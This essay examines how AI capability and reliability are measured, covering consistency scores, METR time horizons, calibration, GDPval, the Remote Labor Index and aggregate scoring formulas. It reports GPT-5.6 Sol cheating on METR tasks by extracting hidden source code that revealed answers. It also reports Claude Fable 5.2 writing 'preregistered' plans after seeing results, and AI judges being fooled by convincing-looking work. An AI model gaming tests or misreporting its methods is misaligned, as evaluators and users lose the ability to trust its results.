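|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs go the same way | Five runs of each task, comparing results, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Small changes do no harm | Five rewordings of each task, tools that fail 20% of the time, altered data formats |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches results | The model rates its confidence after finishing |
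| Safety | Failures do little damage | Another language model looks for broken rules, such as a wrong refund, and grades their severity |

They measure the consistency of results by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. Over many runs, Model A would score 1 and Model B would score 0. With only five runs per task, as in this experiment, a model like B would score about 0.2.

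Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Even recent models often failed a task that they had solved on another run, although the researchers turned off random token selection wherever a model allowed it. Rounding errors and changes in server load can still alter the output, and a single different token early on can lead an agent to act differently from then on. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions, whereas one would expect a person to have more trouble with the broken tools.

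The formula for consistency makes some of this look worse than it is. A model that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score of 1. If its successor solves the task half the time, the score drops to 0, though nearly everyone would prefer the successor. This may partly explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models also already scored close to full marks for coping with broken tools and altered formats, so these parts of the overall score had little room to improve.

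The size of the lag therefore depends on how one measures it, and the evidence comes from two benchmarks with one harness each. But current models still fail at tasks they have shown they can do, and neither objection explains why. Safety improved more clearly, as the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, although incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

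METR's time horizon measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it at a given success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, not the time the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

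On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. GPT-5, released three months earlier, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025). Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5's, but their 80% horizons were nearly equal.

A 50% horizon is ambiguous in the same way as the results of Models A and B, since a model might reach 50% by solving half the tasks every time or by solving each task half the time. GPT-5 did some of both. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest, so it solved roughly two thirds at least once.

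In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objected to the excitement about newer results, arguing that a graph based on only 50% success "does not address reliable performance". He is right that 50% is a low bar for most work, and a higher bar can shorten the horizon considerably. For Opus 4.5, the odds of success fall from 4 to 1 (80%) on 27-minute tasks to even (50%) on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes. Task length doubles about 3.4 times over that range, so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds.

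That figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons.

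Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours at 50% success and, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about 4 hours at 80%. METR had changed its set of tasks, so the comparison with Opus 4.5 is inexact. But the rise from 27 minutes to 4 hours at 80% is far too large to dismiss, and it suggests that progress on this stricter measure had stalled only briefly between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

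### Too few long tasks

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. The times humans need for the tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January 2026, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

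Cheating was an even bigger problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts, and METR did not consider any of the values reliable. Repeating the tasks more often would not have helped, because a model that cheats successfully on every trial gets a perfect pass^k.

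Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present new results, which METR published in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. For example, METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

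### Easy questions and confident mistakes

Users can work around an unreliable model if its failures are predictable. They might trust it with easy questions and check the hard ones, or rely on it to answer "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested both approaches in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They compared successive models from several families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, using estimates of how hard people would find each item.

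Questions that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too. But the larger and more heavily trained models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, including the lowest, and much of their improvement came on hard questions. They were also less likely to decline to answer. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that they tended to give plausible wrong answers instead.

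A model can become more accurate and less trustworthy at once. In an invented example, an old model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. A new one answers 70 correctly, gets 28 wrong and declines 2. When the new model gives an answer, it is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 17% for the old one. If a user can't tell right answers from wrong ones and mistakes have serious consequences, the old model may be the better choice.

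Ordinary scoring favours the new model's tendency to guess. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model trained to maximise such a score should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses w points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above w / (1 + w). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

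The models in the *Nature* study are old. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a large Llama model, but these examples don't show how common such failures are. Rabanser and colleagues tested models from 2025 and 2026 more systematically, but they asked the models to rate their confidence after a task, which doesn't show whether a model would decline unprompted.

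They measured two properties of that confidence. Calibration means that when a model's confidence is 70%, it is right about 70% of the time. Discrimination means that its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. A model with 70% confidence on every task that got 70% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which results to check. Recent models, especially Claude models, were much better calibrated than early ones. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

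The problem of confident mistakes therefore seems to have eased but not disappeared. The claim about easy questions is harder to update, because those tests did not compare easy and hard questions in the same way. The chatbots' advice to walk to the repair shop shows that leading models of late 2025 still got some very easy questions wrong, but only a large sample of easy questions could show whether such mistakes had become rarer.

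### Reporting breadth and reliability together

A tester could measure both with one experiment:

1. Fix the list of tasks, the quality floor and the harness in advance, and group the tasks by kind of work.
2. Run each task at least ten times from a fresh start. Then run several rewordings and record them separately, so that sensitivity to wording doesn't get mixed up with variation between identical runs.
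3. Record whether each run succeeded, failed or ended with the model declining, and ask for its confidence. Inspect successes for cheating, and inspect tasks that every run failed for errors in the answer key.
4. For each kind of work, publish the share of tasks solved at least once, the average success rate and the share solved every time. Add the share of failures in which the model declined or gave a clear warning.
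5. Publish the number of successes on each task, so that others can calculate pass^k for the k they care about.

For a hypothetical model with ten runs per task, the report might look like this:

| | Solved at least once | Average | Solved ten times out of ten | Failures with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 78% | 74% | 70% | 10% |
| Programming | 92% | 74% | 48% | 40% |

The averages for translation and programming are equal, but the two call for different precautions. Nearly all the translation failures are on tasks that the model never gets right, perhaps in a few languages, so a user should identify those tasks and send them elsewhere. More of the programming failures are on tasks that the model sometimes gets right, so running the tests and trying again would fix many of them.

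A model with a 74% chance of success on a task would still succeed ten times in a row about one time in twenty, so ten successes out of ten don't prove near-perfect reliability. Ruling out a success rate below 90% with 95% confidence takes 29 successes without a failure, and ruling out one below 99% takes 299. That many trials are practical for a short program that runs in seconds, but hardly for a task that takes an agent a day.

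## Evidence from real work

Repeating a day's work dozens of times is expensive, so studies of real jobs usually give a model one attempt at each task and spend the money on judging the results. Some judges compare the model's work with a professional's, others decide whether a client would accept it, and others imagine what a manager would say about it. Models have done well by some of these standards and very badly by others, sometimes within the same few months.

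### Consultants with and without GPT-4

The "jagged technological frontier" that Ethan Mollick mentioned to Karpathy comes from a randomised trial at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in prompting. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups is unlikely to mean only that better consultants are keener on AI.

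About half of the consultants did 18 tasks that the researchers expected GPT-4 to help with, such as thinking up a new shoe and planning its launch. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders scored the quality of their work more than 40% higher. The weaker half improved by 43% on their earlier scores, and the stronger half by 17%.

The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers designed the case so that the spreadsheet suggested a tempting wrong answer that the interview notes corrected. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4. The AI users' written recommendations nevertheless scored higher for quality, even when they recommended the wrong brand.

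This is strong evidence that the same model can help skilled people with one task and mislead them on another that looks no harder. It doesn't show how common the misleading kind is, because the researchers picked a task they knew GPT-4 got wrong. The trial also measured people working with a model, not the model alone, and many consultants followed GPT-4's advice on the brands when they could have ignored it.

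The numbers are now out of date, since a current model might well notice the clue in the interviews. Some of the same researchers ran a later trial with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), in which individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. That trial had no task chosen because the model would get it wrong, so it provides evidence about the gains but not about whether the losses have persisted. A replication would need new tasks that the newest models get wrong, and these have presumably become harder to find.

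### Blind comparisons with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compared models' work directly with that of professionals. The benchmark, which OpenAI runs, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a customer from a price list. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines two field reports into one report on an insurance claim.

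Experts in the occupation then compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. When the benchmark launched in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, winning or tying just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI created the benchmark, so a competitor's model coming first is mildly reassuring.

By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI. It won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%. Adding wins and ties flatters a model slightly, because two equally good competitors would each win or tie more than half the time:

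win-or-tie rate at parity = (1 + tie rate) / 2

With 14% of comparisons tied, a model as good as the professionals would win or tie 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore clearly ahead of them, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 had been slightly behind. GPT-5.2 Pro still lost about a quarter of the comparisons, and an employer would want to know whether a loss meant a clumsier layout or a quote with the wrong prices.

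The comparison also depends on how closely the experts examined the work. Brand and Burnham point out that outsiders know little about what OpenAI did to make the experts judge like paying customers and not just by appearances. This is a concern because graders in the consulting trial liked the writing in recommendations that were wrong.

The tasks are tidier than office work. A model gets everything it needs in the prompt, the attached files or a web search, and it delivers its work once, without being able to ask what the client meant. About 5% of the tasks have become easier with time because a model with web access can now look up events that the tasks treat as being in the future. One, for example, asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period lay ahead.

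### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly through the website Upwork. The projects range from architecture and product design to audio editing and data analysis. For each one, the model gets the client's brief and the input files. Three evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

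At the launch in October 2025, the best system was Manus, a commercial AI agent, which completed six projects, or 2.5%. Freelancers had earned $1,720 for those six, which is 1.2% of the $143,991 paid for all the projects, so Manus's successes were mostly on the cheaper jobs.

Many of the failures were crude. About 18% of the submissions had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video that should have lasted eight minutes. Evaluators marked down 46% for poor quality. One common fault was a house that looked different from one drawing to the next. The successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, reports and interactive charts.

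The rate has since risen sharply. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported these results in July 2026:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leader | 4.2% | 10 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an early figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, which is now slightly out of date. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* still ranks Fable 5 first and doesn't list GPT-6 Astra. With only 240 projects, a rate like Fable 5's could be nearly five percentage points higher or lower just because of which projects were chosen, but the rise from six successes to 38 is much too large to be due to chance.

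Better models explain only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, because the harness also improved. The original budget was $30 per project, and early tests had a one-hour time limit. The 2026 tests allowed up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client might. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The newer setup seems a fair way to find out what a model can do.

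The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match human decisions about earlier models, then applied it to newer ones. The judge ranked the models well but passed far too many of the newer models' projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

In one project, for example, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look at it, which current agents are bad at. As AI models get better at making their work look convincing, a judge who only glances at it will overrate them by more.

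### 74% and 4%

In February 2026 the best GDPval score was 74% and the best Remote Labor Index score was 4%. The difference between models explains almost none of this. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of the time on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting, while the versions of it on the Remote Labor Index got 2.5% at most. Brand and Burnham also reviewed a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, which fell in between:

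| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, in banking, consulting and law | 240 freelance projects |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Written answers | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Experts, against a professional's work | An AI, against a checklist | Evaluators, against a freelancer's work |
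| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The greater length of freelance projects is a weak explanation for models' lower success on them. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, yet models did much worse on it than on GDPval, although this comparison is rough because its makers designed the tasks to be hard for models. The Remote Labor Index provides better evidence, because success within it does not fall as projects get longer and, if anything, rises slightly. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

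The grading standard doesn't explain much either. Both benchmarks count work as a success if it is at least as good as a professional's, although asking whether a client would accept it may make evaluators a little stricter.

Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work tested. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which suits a system trained on text. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of visual and audio projects, partly because evaluators needed to inspect everything in a web browser. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming for this reason, and models would probably have done better at it. They also left out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, and including it might have lowered the scores.

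Neither number is a good estimate of how much computer work a model can do. Both benchmarks are broad for the field, but someone who saw only one would badly misjudge what GPT-5.2 could do. A claim that a model can do "most remote work" therefore depends heavily on how much of that work is writing.

### Three quality floors for thousands of tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, gave up side-by-side comparison to cover far more tasks. They started with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and what people in them do. They used GPT-4 to pick out those in which a language model could save an estimated 10% or more of the time, which left 11,768. They then used GPT-5 to write short, concrete examples of these tasks.

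The published results cover 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five models' answers to the same example, without being told that AI had written them. The scale runs from 1 to 9, and a rating of 7 or more means that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The top three ratings give three quality floors:

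| Quality floor | Answers that reach it | If excluded tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| 7: just good enough | 60% | 38% |
| 8: as good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 31% |
| 9: better than an average worker's | 27% | 17% |

The last column is a rough calculation. It multiplies each figure by 62.6%, the share of O*NET tasks that GPT-4 kept, which assumes that models would fail at every task GPT-4 rejected. Most of the rejected tasks are physical work, so this column is suited to assessing models across all human jobs, but not on text tasks alone.

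Raising the standard for success from "just good enough" to "better than average" cuts the share of successful answers by more than half. Most of that drop comes between "average" and "better than average", because about five in six of the answers a manager would accept were also as good as an average worker's.

These percentages roughly measure breadth at each floor, but they pool strong and weak models, and the best models did better. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models gave acceptable answers 60% of the time in the spring of 2024 and over 70% of the time in the summer of 2025.

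How the models compare with human workers is less certain. If an average worker is one in the middle of the range, a randomly chosen worker should do at least average work about half the time, which would put the pool of models almost exactly level with people. But the raters saw no human answers, so nobody knows how they would have scored them. METR had its maintainers review human-written fixes for this reason, and a similar check would have been very useful here. The raters also only read the answers, and didn't have to send them to a customer and deal with the consequences.

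### Even across occupations, uneven across formats

Success varied surprisingly little between occupations. Across the 22 job families, the share of acceptable answers ranged from 49.8% in law to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. Computing and mathematics scored 55.6%, below food preparation at 64.8%. However, the study covers only the parts of each job that can be done in writing, and those may be easier in food preparation than in computing.

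A range of 19 points is much smaller than the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. One reason may be that every task in the study has the same format. The example is about 150 words long and contains all the information needed, and the answer is text of no more than 700 words. Careless ratings would also make occupations look more alike than they are, though Mertens and colleagues discarded about 43% of their initial data because of quality problems. The studies suggest that models are fairly even across subjects when the work consists of short pieces of text, but very uneven when it involves other kinds of files.

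Models did only slightly worse on longer tasks. Their success rate was about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long, a much smaller drop than METR found in its mostly technical tasks. Mertens and colleagues compare this pattern to a rising tide, in which performance improves on short and long tasks together. The alternative is a crashing wave, in which models quickly go from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them.

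The flat line may be partly due to the set-up. If a job takes a person 20 hours, much of that time probably goes into finding information, waiting for colleagues and correcting early mistakes. A prompt that supplies all the information removes a good part of what made the job long. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they had to leave out work with files, software and repeated conversations. But the Remote Labor Index involves files and software, and job length predicted difficulty poorly there too.

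If the trend continues, they project that leading models will do acceptable work on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, and better-than-average work on 78% to 91%. They call this an upper bound because the growth in computing power behind recent progress may be hard to sustain. The better-than-average threshold is also harder to extrapolate from, because it depends most on how generously raters give scores of nine.

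### Matching abilities to jobs

Testing a model on every task in every job is impossible, so an employer has to predict how it will do on untested tasks. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) propose making this prediction by measuring a system's basic abilities and asking employees which abilities their work requires.

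They compare AI systems to a high jumper. Her 85% success rate means little unless you know how high the bar was, but if you know she can jump two metres, you can predict how she will do at any height. To measure AI systems in a similar way, they took about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models label how much each question demands of abilities such as planning, language or social understanding. They then used a statistical model to estimate, from each system's right and wrong answers, the highest level of demand it could meet for each ability.

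For the other half, 410 employees in fields from warehousing to programming chose the five activities most important to their jobs. For each activity they designed an imaginary robot helper by dividing 100 points between the five abilities it would need most. The suitability of a system for an activity combines its ability levels a₁, a₂ and so on, using the employees' points as weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1:

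suitability = a₁^w₁ × a₂^w₂ × …

Suppose a system has a level of 20 in language and 5 in planning. For an activity in which language has 80% of the weight and planning 20%, its suitability is 20^0.8 × 5^0.2, or about 15. If the weights are swapped, it is about 7. These numbers are useful only for comparison, and Prunty and colleagues say they are not chances of success. The weights measure how much an ability matters to a job, but not how much of it the job needs. Language might have 80% of the weight in both proofreading and court interpreting, yet a system could be good enough for one and far too weak for the other.

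Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems and found that performance varied more between abilities than between companies' models. If that holds up, an employer should spend more time choosing which tasks to hand over than whose model to buy. They also found that different workplace activities draw on much the same core abilities. If most activities need a similar mix, their method will give a system similar scores for most of them, and the scores won't help much to identify the ones it would do badly.

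The profiles also have gaps. The two language models' labels differed too much on attention and self-control, and on remembering to do something later, so Prunty and colleagues dropped both abilities, though the second matters in an assistant. No question in the final set made the highest level of demand on any ability, so the profiles are less informative about the hardest work. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which tasks are worth piloting, which is about all the method can support for now.

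### One professor's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2026 Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing about trying Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch. He asked whether it was AGI, which he defined as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. This definition is close to the Competent level in Morris and colleagues' grid, with the comparison group narrowed to experts. His answer was "almost", and he calls the result "Jagged AGI".

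He set it several large jobs, and his account of the flaws is as useful as his praise:

| Job | What it produced | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a tiny keyboard into a games console | Six working games at the first attempt, without public instructions | Nothing he mentions |
| Launch a business needing 20 minutes of his time a month | A plan for a newsletter on upcoming park and water projects, with sample issues drawn from 201 local governments' agendas | He stopped it before launch, and parts of the necessary set-up did not exist |
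| Recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 | A website on 35 major works, with no major factual errors that he could find | The first version was joyless, the second childish, and some readings of poems ignored what Auden had said about them |
| Do original research on entrepreneurship | A paper estimating that company registrations in Colorado rose about 17% when the fee fell from $50 to $1 | It was 182 pages long, and no human has fully checked it |

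On a first read, he thought the research paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But he had asked Fable to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to the methods before seeing the results. Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in. A reader who trusted a mention of preregistration would badly overestimate the strength of the evidence. As with GPT-5.5's bathroom, the visible part looks professional, but the fault lies in how the work was done.

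Mollick can judge a business plan or a paper on entrepreneurship as well as almost anyone, and he says the plan would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had written it. He is less clearly qualified to judge Auden scholarship, where he relied on his own checks and on other AI systems. He knew throughout that the work was AI-generated, and he had no human work on the same tasks to compare it with.

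A company chooses who gets early access to its product, and is unlikely to choose people who will be unfair to it. Other people can't repeat the trials until the launch, and by then the first impressions have spread. Mollick also chose his own tasks, so he could pick ones that interested him and that he thought a model might manage. He knows a great deal about prompting, and when the Auden website went wrong he gave Fable further instructions, which a beginner might not have known how to do.

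His successes therefore show that the model can do such things at least once, with a skilled person supervising. They don't show how often it would succeed, and four or five jobs, however impressive, are too few to establish "most intellectual tasks". The failures are stronger evidence, because the model failed even under conditions that favoured it. On the Auden website, for example, Fable did not notice any of the problems itself, though it fixed each one within minutes of being told about it.

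The business would have been the most demanding test, because customers would have decided whether the work was worth paying for. Fable estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped at the demonstration because he worried that people would pay for something poor.

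## Combining breadth and quality in one score

Ethan Mollick weighed Claude Fable 5.2's successes against its flaws in his head and decided it was "almost" AGI. A formula makes the weighing explicit, so other people can see the assumptions behind it. Whoever writes one has to decide which tasks to include, how to scale the scores, how to weight each task, and whether strength on one task can make up for weakness on another.

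GPT-5's ten ability scores are a good test case because they include two perfect scores and a zero. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, Hendrycks and colleagues' scores are 90 for general knowledge, 100 for reading and writing, 100 for mathematics, 70 for reasoning, 40 for working memory, 0 for storing long-term memories, 40 for retrieving them, 40 for vision, 60 for hearing and 30 for speed.

### The weighted average

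The most common formula is the weighted average, which Dhar and colleagues use to define generality. Hendrycks and colleagues weight ten abilities equally to prioritize breadth, which gives GPT-5 a score of 57. If memory storage had 30% of the weight and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would be 44.

An average is a compensatory score, meaning strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Under equal weights, going from 0 to 10 in memory storage adds as much to the score as going from 90 to 100 in general knowledge. I doubt many users would value the two changes equally, since the first might let a model remember their name and the second would probably go unnoticed.

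### Weighting every possible task by its simplicity

Somebody has to choose which tasks go into an average. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid that choice by including every task that a computer could set. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar if it is right. Chess also fits this description, as would translating for a paying client.

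Their formula is

universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in an environment. K is the environment's complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the score, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit program. Equal weights wouldn't work because there are infinitely many environments.

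Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next number is 58, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Giving simpler environments more weight rewards agents that apply the razor.

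The formula sensibly gives narrow machines low scores. IBM's Deep Blue played superb chess but could do nothing else, and chess has a tiny weight because its description is fairly long. Legg and Hutter concluded that a very basic program that just remembers which actions have brought rewards would score higher than Deep Blue.

However, any particular real job also has a long description. If it took 1,000 bits to describe a client's translation work, doing it perfectly would add at most 2^(−1000) to the score. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length. Switching languages changes the lengths by a limited number of bits, which is negligible for many theoretical purposes, but a 20-bit change alters a weight by a factor of about a million. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions in many environments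 but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Like the program lengths in Chollet's definition, K cannot be calculated exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a workable substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that the definition was not straightforward to turn into a practical test. Universal intelligence is the most serious attempt to define generality without favouring particular tasks, but it is little help in comparing GPT-5 with its successors.

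### Floors and the weakest ability

Neither of these formulas has a quality floor. The simplest score that does is a count:

count = number of abilities that score at or above the floor

GPT-5 scores at or above a floor of 40 on eight of the ten abilities. Three of those scores are exactly 40, so raising the floor to 41 would reduce the count to five. The count also doesn't change when a score improves without crossing the floor. With the floor at 40, GPT-5's vision score could rise from 40 to 99 and the count would still be eight.

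A much stricter rule takes the lowest score as the overall score, so high scores elsewhere can't make up for the worst weakness. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get 0 under this rule because each has a minimum score of 0, even though GPT-5's average is 30 points higher.

Some benchmarks apply a similar rule within each task. GDP.pdf consists of professional questions about long documents, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion on a list written by experts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 33.2%. A model can score this low even if it meets most of the criteria. For example, if each task had 13 criteria and a model had an independent 92% chance of meeting each one, it would pass 0.92¹³, or about 34%, of the tasks. All-or-nothing marking is reasonable for questions about an insurance policy, where one missed exclusion can be expensive, but it would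 be harsh for a reading list.

### Exponents between the average and the minimum

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the ordinary average lets a system look general even if it completely lacks an essential ability. The proposed remedy uses a family of formulas called generalised means:

generalised mean = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Here is what it does to two scores of 90 and 10:

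| Exponent | Name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary average | 50 |
| Approaching 0 | Geometric mean (the square root of 90 × 10) | 30 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 |
| Approaching minus infinity | Minimum | 10 |

Two scores of 50 would give 50 in every row, so lowering the exponent favours even profiles. To avoid picking one exponent, Fourati averages the results over all exponents from −1 to 1. The combined measure is stricter than an ordinary average but less strict than the minimum.

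The right exponent depends on how many abilities the work needs at once, so no fixed range of exponents suits every job. A strict score suits work that uses every ability at every step, because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and a machine is often only as good as its weakest part. But GPT-5 can translate a news article just as well without remembering yesterday's conversation, so its zero for that ability hardly matters in such a job.

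### What to put in place of a zero

Fourati reports 58 for GPT-5's average, 16 for its geometric mean and 24 for the combined measure. The average is a point higher than in Hendrycks and colleagues' table, which is a minor discrepancy. The other two figures have a bigger problem. A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The choice of number matters a great deal:

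| Replacement for the zero | Average | Geometric mean | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 39 | 36 |
| 0.0001 | 57 | 15 | 23 |
| 0.000001 | 57 | 10 | 23 |

Fourati's main text sets the replacement at 0.000001 for scores out of 100. The appendix uses the same number for scores between 0 and 1, equivalent to 0.0001 out of 100. The reported geometric mean of 16 is compatible only with the appendix's value.

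GPT-5 is the same model in all three rows, but its geometric mean falls from 39 to 10 because of a number chosen to keep the formula from breaking down. The combined measure changes little once the replacement is very small, but it still drops by 13 points between the first row and the second. A measure of general intelligence should not change by a third because of one lucky answer, as this one would if GPT-5 had guessed one memory question in a hundred correctly, making its actual score 1 and the first row the one that applies.

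Improving a very weak ability therefore has a large effect on the combined measure. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its average would be only 60, but its combined measure would jump from about 23 to about 54. That jump might be fair if most work depended on memory storage, but the formula doesn't account for which abilities work depends on.

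It can also rank systems in a way that few people would accept. With the replacement that matches Fourati's results, a system with nine perfect scores and one zero gets about 38, while a system that scores 40 on everything gets 40. The second may be the better choice for some jobs, but I can't think of many.

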